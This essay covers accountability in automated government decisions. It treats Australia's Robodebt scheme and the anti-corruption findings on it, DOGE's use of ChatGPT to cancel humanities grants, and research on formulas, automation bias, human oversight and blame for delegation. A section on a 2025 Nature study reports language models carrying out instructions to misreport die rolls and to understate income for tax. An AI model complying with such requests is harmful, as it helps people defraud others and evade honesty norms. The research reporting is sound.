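The government took Deanna Amato's tax refund to pay a supposed welfare debt, and she challenged the debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared by consent that her averaged income could not establish that she owed the money. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay what it had collected. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the end of the scheme to 2020.

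Recipients also brought a class action. In November 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of the refunds, without admitting liability. Shared equally among 400,000 people, that would be A$280 each before legal costs. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful.

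The Royal Commission then uncovered much more about what officials had known, and members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million. The secrecy of departmental advice had affected their compensation too, because they had first settled without seeing some of the strongest evidence.

Refunds could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission found that the demands had caused suffering to recipients and their families and had made many people feel like criminals. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017.

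### Six people in a sealed chapter

Holmes delivered her report on 7 July 2023. It had 990 pages, 57 recommendations and a sealed chapter, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). In that chapter she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal body that had opened days earlier.

In April 2024 a deputy commissioner decided that the NACC would take no action on any of the six. After complaints, the NACC's inspector examined how it had reached the decision. The head of the NACC, Paul Brereton, had declared a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The inspector found that he had mismanaged it through a mistake of law or fact, which amounted to "officer misconduct". The finding concerned his handling of the decision and did not establish that any of the six had acted corruptly.

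The NACC then appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider the referrals. He recommended investigating all six. Another deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, led the investigation, and Brereton took no part in it, according to the NACC's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). She held 35 days of private hearings and published her findings on 11 March 2026.

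| Person and post at the time | What the Royal Commission alleged | NACC finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, DHS | Misled Cabinet in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading DSS |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
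| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, DHS | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, DHS | Took part in misleading Cabinet; in 2017 stopped work on legal advice and told PwC not to deliver its report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled in 2015 | No corrupt conduct |

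Kilgour found that Withnell had deliberately deceived DSS but was not satisfied that he had meant to deceive Cabinet. She thought Ryman and Britton might have persuaded him by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no new law. She found it most likely that Golightly had demanded a solution and that Withnell was too worn down to resist. Several witnesses described Golightly as a bully whom staff were afraid to contradict. Golightly died before either inquiry began and could not give her own account. Kilgour added that an order from Golightly would not have excused Withnell.

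Kilgour rejected part of the Royal Commission's finding about Wilson. She did not think Wilson had misled the Ombudsman's staff at a first meeting in January 2017, because that meeting was only meant to plan the inquiry. She found that the corrupt conduct was in the department's responses the following month.

The two inquiries also disagreed about Morrison. The briefing he read in February 2015 mentioned a need for legislation, but the proposal he took to Cabinet in March said there was none. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. Kilgour accepted his evidence that he saw no inconsistency between the two documents, since departments often settled their differences while developing a proposal. She also found that he had never told officials to avoid legislation, although Golightly seems to have believed he wanted them to.

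Kilgour thinks asking might not have helped. The head of DSS would probably have asked Wilson, who would have asked one of her managers, and Morrison would have heard that the department now understood better how the scheme complied with the law. That is plausible, but a minister who was not a lawyer could more easily have asked how DHS would check about ten times as many people without more staff. A truthful answer would have been that DHS wouldn't check most of them.

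Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result and said it cleared him of misleading Cabinet. Kilgour concluded that he had no reason to realise the proposal was misleading, but noted that Australian ministers answer to Cabinet for their departments' failings even when they are not personally at fault. She agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of the scheme's administration, and distinguished serious maladministration from corruption.

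Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The NACC can compel witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Kilgour concluded that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. This legal protection is partly why her hearings produced a fuller account of what the two officials had done.

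Both had already retired, so their departments could not dismiss them. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow formal disciplinary findings against former public servants.

De Somerville called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing". The high standard of proof protects officials, as it should protect anyone accused of a crime. Under Robodebt, however, the government could collect a debt if the recipient failed to disprove it, without having to show that the person probably owed the money.

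## The US humanities grants: cancelled with ChatGPT's answers

Officials designed Robodebt's averaging rule, so the inquiries could ask who had approved it. In an American case, government lawyers argued that the disputed judgments had come from ChatGPT.

In early April 2025 the federal government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers, museums and universities. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that Congress created in 1965. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that President Trump had set up that January, drew up the lists of grants to cancel, partly by asking ChatGPT whether a project related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

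On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) reconstructs the procedure from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### How the agency normally chooses

An application for an NEH grant first goes to a panel of specialists and then to the agency's staff, who make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chair and 26 private citizens appointed by the president, reviews it next. The chair has the final say but must normally wait for the Council's advice. Adam Wolfson, who has twice been the agency's acting chairman, testified that chairs follow that advice more than 90 percent of the time.

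The NEH rarely cancelled grants. Wolfson could remember only a couple of cancellations in his about two decades there, and the examples he gave involved people who had broken the terms of their grants. He knew of no grant cancelled because a new administration disliked the topic.

Grantees therefore made plans that depended on the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. She says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job. Her grant ended on 3 April 2025, four weeks before it was due to start.

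### From a short description to a letter

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants for DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology" as far as the law allowed. NEH staff began the review by going through the awards made since January 2021 and rating each one high, medium, low or not applicable.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, run a grant programme or assessed humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and started lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

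Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications or the specialists' assessments.

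The words "at all" set the threshold about as low as it could go. The staff's ratings could distinguish a project with a faint connection to DEI from one devoted to it, but a yes could mean either. A search for anything related to DEI was also likely to catch projects on the culture of minority and tribal communities, which Congress had told the NEH to support.

These are some of the answers Fox received:

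| Project | Answer | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | It celebrates historic architecture and culture |
| Digitising Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | It shares cultural heritage |
| A history of how the plastics industry lobbied cities | Yes | The industry influenced waste and building rules |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises Chinese American veterans |
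| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

The two veterans' projects come closest here to a controlled comparison. They differed in more than ethnicity, but ChatGPT's stated reason for answering yes was that the veterans were Chinese American. The answer about plastics never connects the subject to DEI. It is also almost 180 characters long, well over Fox's limit, so a glance would have shown that ChatGPT was not following the instructions. Fox pasted such answers into his spreadsheets word for word.

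McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied these reasons to satisfy a user who seemed to want them. That is a guess, and ChatGPT did not always say yes, as its answer about West Texas shows. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the reasons it gave. Someone could test this by running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI added to the question and "at all" removed.

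Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings and sent the result to Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the entries in the column headed "DEI Rationale". He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for this.

On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox that DOGE should let a project's funding continue if the rationale for the project made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

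Fox sent the termination letters from an email address outside the NEH. They ended with McDonald's typed signature, which DOGE had added with his permission. One version told grantees that their project no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with the grant's terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken them. That version did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

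The letter invited recipients to email McDonald with "only urgent questions". DOGE had just turned down McDonald's own request for exceptions. This was an unusually complete accountability sink, in Davies's sense, because McDonald partly agreed with the grantees who might complain to him.

### An anthology of Soviet Jewish fiction

One of the grants supported *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. According to its description, the project addressed how to bear witness, remember the victims and go on living after such destruction. ChatGPT labelled the project "#DEI" because it explored Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust and highlighted witnessing, memory and resilience.

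That is a fair summary of the book, but it gives no reason to think that the anthology promotes any policy. Trump's order told agencies to identify grantees whose funding went to provide or advance DEI programmes, and a collection of stories about the Holocaust is not such a programme. Fox had asked a much broader question, whether the project related to DEI at all, and the anthology lost its grant because of the answer.

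McDonald did draw this distinction when lawyers questioned him about other grants. One, which Fox had put on the list, was for a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall, a Catholic university in New Jersey. McDonald said the grant did not relate to DEI and that he would not call it wasteful.

Fox took the opposite view of *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. He testified that ChatGPT had classified it correctly, because a film about marginalised women's voices during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI". The two men disagreed about what DEI means, not about what the projects contained, and Fox had left the definition to ChatGPT.

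The anthology might well have lost its money without ChatGPT. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 of the Biden administration's grants survived. With around 97 percent cancelled, a classifier could have made little difference to which grants were cut. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because of a DEI label, so roughly 400 of the listed grants had no such label.

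A grant could not be kept if ChatGPT answered yes, according to Cavanaugh, but it could still be cancelled if the answer was no. McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". For many grants, ChatGPT may mainly have supplied a written reason for a decision that DOGE would have made anyway.

### What the judge decided

Two groups sued, one made up of three scholarly associations, including the American Council of Learned Societies, and the other of the Authors Guild and seven grantees, including Kadetsky. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. McMahon ordered it to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more. Like Uber's drivers, the grantees had to go to court to learn how they had been judged, but they learned much more than the drivers did.

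McMahon decided the case without a trial because she found that nobody could seriously dispute the important facts. She ruled for the grantees on three grounds.

Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to fund humanities projects and gave DOGE no power over the grants. The government had told the Supreme Court, in a public records case, that DOGE's role was purely advisory, but McMahon found that DOGE made the decisions at the NEH. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", but he had written the opposite in an email on 1 April, and he could not explain why some grants had survived.

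McMahon called McDonald's signature a fig leaf, and it still misleads people. The Free Speech Center's case summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, states that McDonald cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates. But Fox and Cavanaugh were not his subordinates, and they had overruled him.

The First Amendment lets the government promote its own opinions, but NEH grants pay private people to express theirs. McMahon held that the government may not take back that money because it dislikes a viewpoint. She found that DOGE had done this to projects it associated with DEI, and had also penalised grantees for their supposed association with the Biden administration.

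**Equal protection.** Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government needs a very strong justification to treat people differently by race or religion, and a strong one to do so by sex. McMahon found that DOGE had used all three as reasons to cancel grants. Fox testified, for example, that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

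The first ground, that DOGE had no authority to cancel any grant, has nothing to do with AI. It would apply even if Fox had read every application in full and written a thoughtful page about each. Much of the equal protection case would also stand without ChatGPT, because Fox himself had typed "gay" and "tribal" into his keyword search.

Better software would not have solved the free speech problem either. McMahon thought many of the labels were nonsense, but she held that this did not matter legally, because the government had acted on what it believed the projects expressed. A more accurate classifier might have spared the Boston Pops recordings, but it would also have more reliably identified projects with the disfavoured viewpoint, which are the projects the First Amendment most clearly protects.

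### Whose classification was it?

The government's lawyers argued there was no real constitutional problem because any viewpoint-based classification was ChatGPT's doing. They said Fox had used it only to identify how a grant might relate to DEI. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step".

This argument could have some force in a case where software sorts the applications but an official then reads each one and forms an opinion, because the software's mistakes need not affect the decision. But neither Fox nor the government could point to a grant for which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the funding. When lawyers questioned him about particular grants, he defended ChatGPT's answers.

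McMahon compared the argument to a catchphrase of the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, who excused her behaviour by saying that the devil had made her do it. ChatGPT, she wrote, was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers. She added that lawyers caught citing cases that a chatbot had invented could offer the same excuse, but that most accept their punishment. She did not need to decide the philosophical question of whether a machine can be responsible.

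Under the ruling, an agency is responsible for a tool's output once it adopts that output as part of an official decision, whether or not it checks the output first. If Fox had reviewed ChatGPT's answers and thrown out a third of them, that would have changed which grants DOGE cancelled, but the government, not ChatGPT, would still have been responsible for the remaining classifications. The Free Speech Center suggests that this part of the opinion could set a precedent, though for now it is the view of one trial court.

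McMahon did not decide whether an agency may use such a tool carefully. Suppose the NEH's chair has software search the files for grantees who have not filed their financial reports, and a staff member then phones each one to ask what happened. Nothing in the ruling forbids this. The chair has the authority to enforce reporting rules, the criterion has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, and the staff member can correct the software's mistakes.

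The grantees also made a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act that might have produced a more general answer. The Act lets a court overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which includes decisions without a reasoned explanation. A judge applying that test could have asked whether a one-line answer about an undefined term is a rational basis for cancelling a grant. McMahon did not decide the claim. The grantees had already won on other grounds, and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it.

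### The government's case and the money

The government said it was lawfully carrying out the president's directives, ending DEI grants and reducing spending, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). A president who campaigns against certain kinds of spending and wins has a good claim to stop it. McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer different projects in future, within the limits Congress has set.

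The government also relied on Supreme Court decisions that allow it to pay for one activity and not another. In one, Congress had barred a family-planning programme from funding abortion, and the responsible department wrote rules to enforce the ban. McMahon replied that Congress had set no comparable limit on humanities grants and had asked the NEH to support many of the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying. An administration that wants the NEH to fund different work can ask Congress to change the law, or can have the chair choose different projects in the next round.

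The government's best argument was probably that the grantees had sued in the wrong court. The Tucker Act sends most claims for money under federal contracts to a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court sided at least partly with the government on this point in disputes over cancelled grants. The second put on hold a lower court's order that had set aside the cancellation of health research grants, and the humanities grantees wanted a similar order.

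McMahon found those cases different because the grantees in her case relied on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's authority, and asked her to undo the cancellations, not to order payment. Her reading is reasonable, but the justices were badly split in the second case, and other judges may read it differently. An appeals court that did so could overturn her decision without approving of what DOGE did.

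Her view of the Tucker Act also limits what the grantees have won. In 2025 she temporarily suspended the cancellations and stopped the NEH from committing the money elsewhere. The 2026 ruling made the block on the cancellations permanent. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's note, says the ruling requires the NEH to reinstate the grants and bars the government from reallocating the money. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the government has to withdraw its letters but does not have to pay immediately.

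A grantee could therefore have a valid grant again and still be waiting for the money. If the NEH did not pay, she might have to bring a second case in the Court of Federal Claims. That court cannot hear a claim while another case based on largely the same facts is pending elsewhere, so she might have to wait for the current case to end first.

On the day of the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal. In August 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing, which may or may not mean an appeal is under way. Kadetsky's grant was supposed to cover the year to 30 April 2026, and McMahon ruled a week after that date.

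## Whether scores decide better, and whether people check them

ChatGPT's one-line answers were a poor substitute for reading a grant application. But many formulas predict at least as well as the experts they replace, and psychologists have had evidence of this since the 1950s.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them the same way every time. He found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, that had tried both on questions such as who would break parole or recover from a mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

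In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared formulas with experts. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. They were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, perhaps because a vivid impression of someone can outweigh duller facts that predict more.

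When a formula and a person do equally well, that is also a reason to use the formula, because it usually costs less to run. But in the few studies that have compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment, the rules have rarely done better. Typically one method rules out disease in more patients and the other misses fewer diagnoses, which suggests that the two mainly differ in their thresholds for ruling out disease.

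Consistency explains much of the formulas' success. Suppose an expert rates the same cases twice, some weeks apart, and her two sets of ratings correlate at *c*. Let *r* be the correlation her ratings would have with the actual outcomes if she always applied her standards the same way. If her departures from those standards are random, her real ratings correlate with the outcomes at only *r*√*c*. With *r* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.6, the result is 0.39. Software that applied her standards consistently would reach 0.5 without using any information she lacks.

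Consistency helps only if the standards are sound. Robodebt's consistent averaging produced the same error for everyone with uneven earnings. The studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed compared predictions with what later happened. Nobody had tested Robodebt's averaging or the DOGE question about DEI in a comparable way before using it, so the success of other formulas is not evidence that either works.

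Meehl also saw that a formula can miss a rare but decisive fact. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows he has just broken his leg, the friend should ignore the formula. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl warned that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many. An expert who rightly overrides the formula for a broken leg may also override it for a mild headache.

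The woman on her way to the funeral is a different kind of exception. The airline's points table made no prediction about her, so better predictions would not have got her a seat.

### The people a better formula gets wrong

Suppose an official decides 1,000 disability claims and gets 200 wrong, and a formula would get 180 wrong. The two will not make all the same mistakes. If both would get the same 120 claims wrong, using the formula would prevent 80 of the official's errors but cause 60 new ones on claims the official would have decided correctly.

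An agency can defend using the formula because it makes 20 fewer errors. But if one of the 60 asks why the agency turned her down, the lower total doesn't explain the decision on her claim. She needs the facts the formula used and someone who can correct them. Providing these would help the agency too. If an appeals desk found and reversed half of the formula's 180 errors without adding new ones, 90 would remain, far fewer than either the official or the formula would make alone.

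So the evidence for formulas is not a reason to stop holding people answerable for the results. It does make it more important to check the scores well, because a reviewer who overrides a good formula on a hunch will make its results worse.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a wrong output because a machine produced it. A reviewer may act on a false alarm, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. **Algorithm aversion** is the opposite tendency, to prefer human judgment even with clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews research on both and reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. Which tendency prevails depends partly on the type of task and on how much of it the software does.

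**Selective adherence** means accepting an output when it fits a stereotype and doubting it when it does not. An institution with an unbiased score and an attentive reviewer could still treat one group worse, because the reviewer would correct mistakes about some people more readily than mistakes about others.

In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on AI in government has to take such biases seriously. They also tested both tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to make a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that human experts had. If people trust machines too readily, they should follow the algorithm more often than the experts.

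| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the experts? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference, so their prejudice would have affected their use of a human adviser's report in the same way.

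The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and an algorithm with discriminatory results had played a part. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from the public, or may have guessed what the experiment was about. If the researchers are right, the effect could fade as officials forget the scandal.

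The experiments' null result on automation bias means only that people did not trust an algorithm more than they trusted human experts. They could still have trusted both too much. If a principal believes a teacher's wrong score, it makes little difference to the teacher whether the principal would have believed a consultant's report just as readily.

### What helps people catch errors

Some of the most encouraging evidence that people check scores comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared these with the scores the software should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval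 to override it.

These workers had taken the call and could look up the family's records, so they had more than the score to go on. A reviewer who sees only a score, such as a marker with a Turnitin percentage, can do little except agree with it or guess.

The way software presents information also affects how well people check it. In a hiring experiment, participants chose applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI system's assessments. They checked the data more thoroughly when the researchers told them about possible system errors, but not when they were told that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also recommend showing more of the detail behind each overall rating.

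That second result seems to conflict with earlier findings that social accountability reduces automation bias. The reason may be that someone who expects to explain a decision to another person has a reason to look for the evidence she will need, while someone who only reads a notice saying she is responsible doesn't have to do anything more. Uber's risk team in Kraków, for example, might have worked differently if each reviewer had had to telephone the driver.

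Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. Requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged made them accept more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. An institution that requires a written explanation for every override, but none for an approval, creates the same incentive to agree.

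Training alone may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored about 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but it does show that doctors with 20 hours of training could still be misled by wrong recommendations.

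A little knowledge of AI may even be worse than none. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those with some knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

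### Whether a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Many laws depend on a person's ability to catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight, including 23 passed or proposed laws. The mildest restrict only decisions that software makes alone, like the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions. Others stress that officials must be free to depart from the software's advice, and the most demanding require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

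Green objects that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make it easier to adopt faulty systems. An agency can answer its critics by saying that an official makes every final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that official.

He wants the main check to come earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the task, and supply evidence that the proposed reviewers can actually oversee it. It would have to publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until a public review had ended in approval. In his view, an agency should not use software that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, whoever checks the results. He does not conclude that governments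 should drop human oversight or never use algorithms.

One reply is that Green's summary of the evidence is too bleak. The Allegheny workers did notice wrong scores, and the Dutch experiments found no special deference to algorithms. Having reviewers who catch some errors is also better than having no reviewers. If software wrongly flags 100 people for fraud and reviewers clear 30 of them, those 30 keep their benefits.

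Green's second objection can still hold if the agency would have rejected the software as too inaccurate had it not been able to promise a review. In that case, the other 70 people lose their benefits because the agency had reviewers. The dispute depends on what an agency would do without reviewers, which is hard to test because nobody can observe the same agency making the choice both with and without them.

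Another reply is that catching errors is only one of a reviewer's purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including giving reasons for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person it concerns. A driver may want a person to hear his side even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But a reviewer who spends two minutes on a file and never speaks to him does not serve that purpose either. The three scholars also recognise that companies may keep a person in place mainly to absorb liability, which supports Green's concern.

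In a partial response to the problem, the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. The hiring experiment offers some support for this, since a warning about errors made people check more. It is less clear whether a warning will still work after a reviewer has read it every day for a year.

Green's own proposal could still fail. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt in advance, relying on a document that misdescribed it. But Cabinet's documents were confidential, and Green asks for public ones. Had they been public, outsiders like Whiteford, who knew how uneven many recipients' earnings are, could have objected before the first letter went out.

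### Telling a machine to cheat

People who give instructions to software may behave differently because it is software. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people act less honestly when a machine does the reporting for them.

The studies used a standard task in which a participant privately rolls a die, reports the result and receives one US cent for each point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, while someone who always reports a six earns 60. The first study had 597 participants. Some reported their own rolls, and the rest had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

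| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six results | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

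The vaguer the instruction, the more people cheated. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the machine will make it, which is harder for someone who has to spell out the lie by writing "if the die shows one, report six". A second study with 801 people gave nearly the same percentages, although participants could choose to report for themselves and only about half chose the machine. Those who chose it may have been less honest to begin with, but this cannot explain the first study's results, because the researchers assigned people at random.

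The 15 percent figure is hard to interpret. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had a 14 percent chance of choosing that position. Some participants may also have seen a middle position as a reasonable compromise rather than an instruction to lie. The result for written rules does not have this weakness, because hardly anyone would write six honest or six dishonest rules by accident. Honesty still fell from 95 to 75 percent with written rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

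In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with written rules. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. When an instruction asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. Three of the four models tested complied 98 percent of the time, and the fourth complied 79 percent of the time.

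A task closer to everyday life gave similar results. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues found that people who instructed a machine wanted it to declare 82.9 percent of their income, against 85.0 percent for those who instructed a person. The gap is small, but a tax office would notice it across a whole country. Machines carried out about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing, which was less than in the dice task but still more than people did.

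The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Cheating fell most when a line added to the user's instructions explicitly forbade the model to misreport die rolls. General reminders about honesty worked less well. An organisation would therefore have to anticipate and explicitly forbid each kind of dishonesty, which is impractical for a tool that thousands of employees use for different tasks.

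Davies doubts that staff will disobey a bad order. Many of the human agents refused an obviously dishonest request, but they risked only a few cents and had no manager, whereas the KLM employees with the squirrels had a government order. Employees are an unreliable safeguard against bad orders, but replacing them with software removes even that safeguard.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where a group has to contribute enough money together to avoid a shared loss. But it also cites earlier work in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person, and in which participants who could choose an agent tended to pick the one who would give least to others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether people use the machine to keep a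 commitment or to avoid admitting what they want.

### Whom observers blame

People also hand unpleasant decisions to other people, and this can help them avoid blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or leave the choice to a second player. The players who lost out could then pay to punish others. They punished the first player if he chose the unfair division himself, but if he delegated and the second player chose it, they mostly punished the second player.

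Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated a task to a machine than to a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports similar evidence from economic games in which a language model sometimes took over a partner's decision. Participants were no less generous when the partner had chosen to delegate than when the model had taken over at random, and they generally considered open delegation appropriate.

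In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car and killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine. A reviewer who misses a software error is in much the same position as a driver who fails to correct the car's mistake.

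A reviewer's choice to follow or reject a system's advice may affect how liable people consider them for any harm. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the doctor's judged liability.

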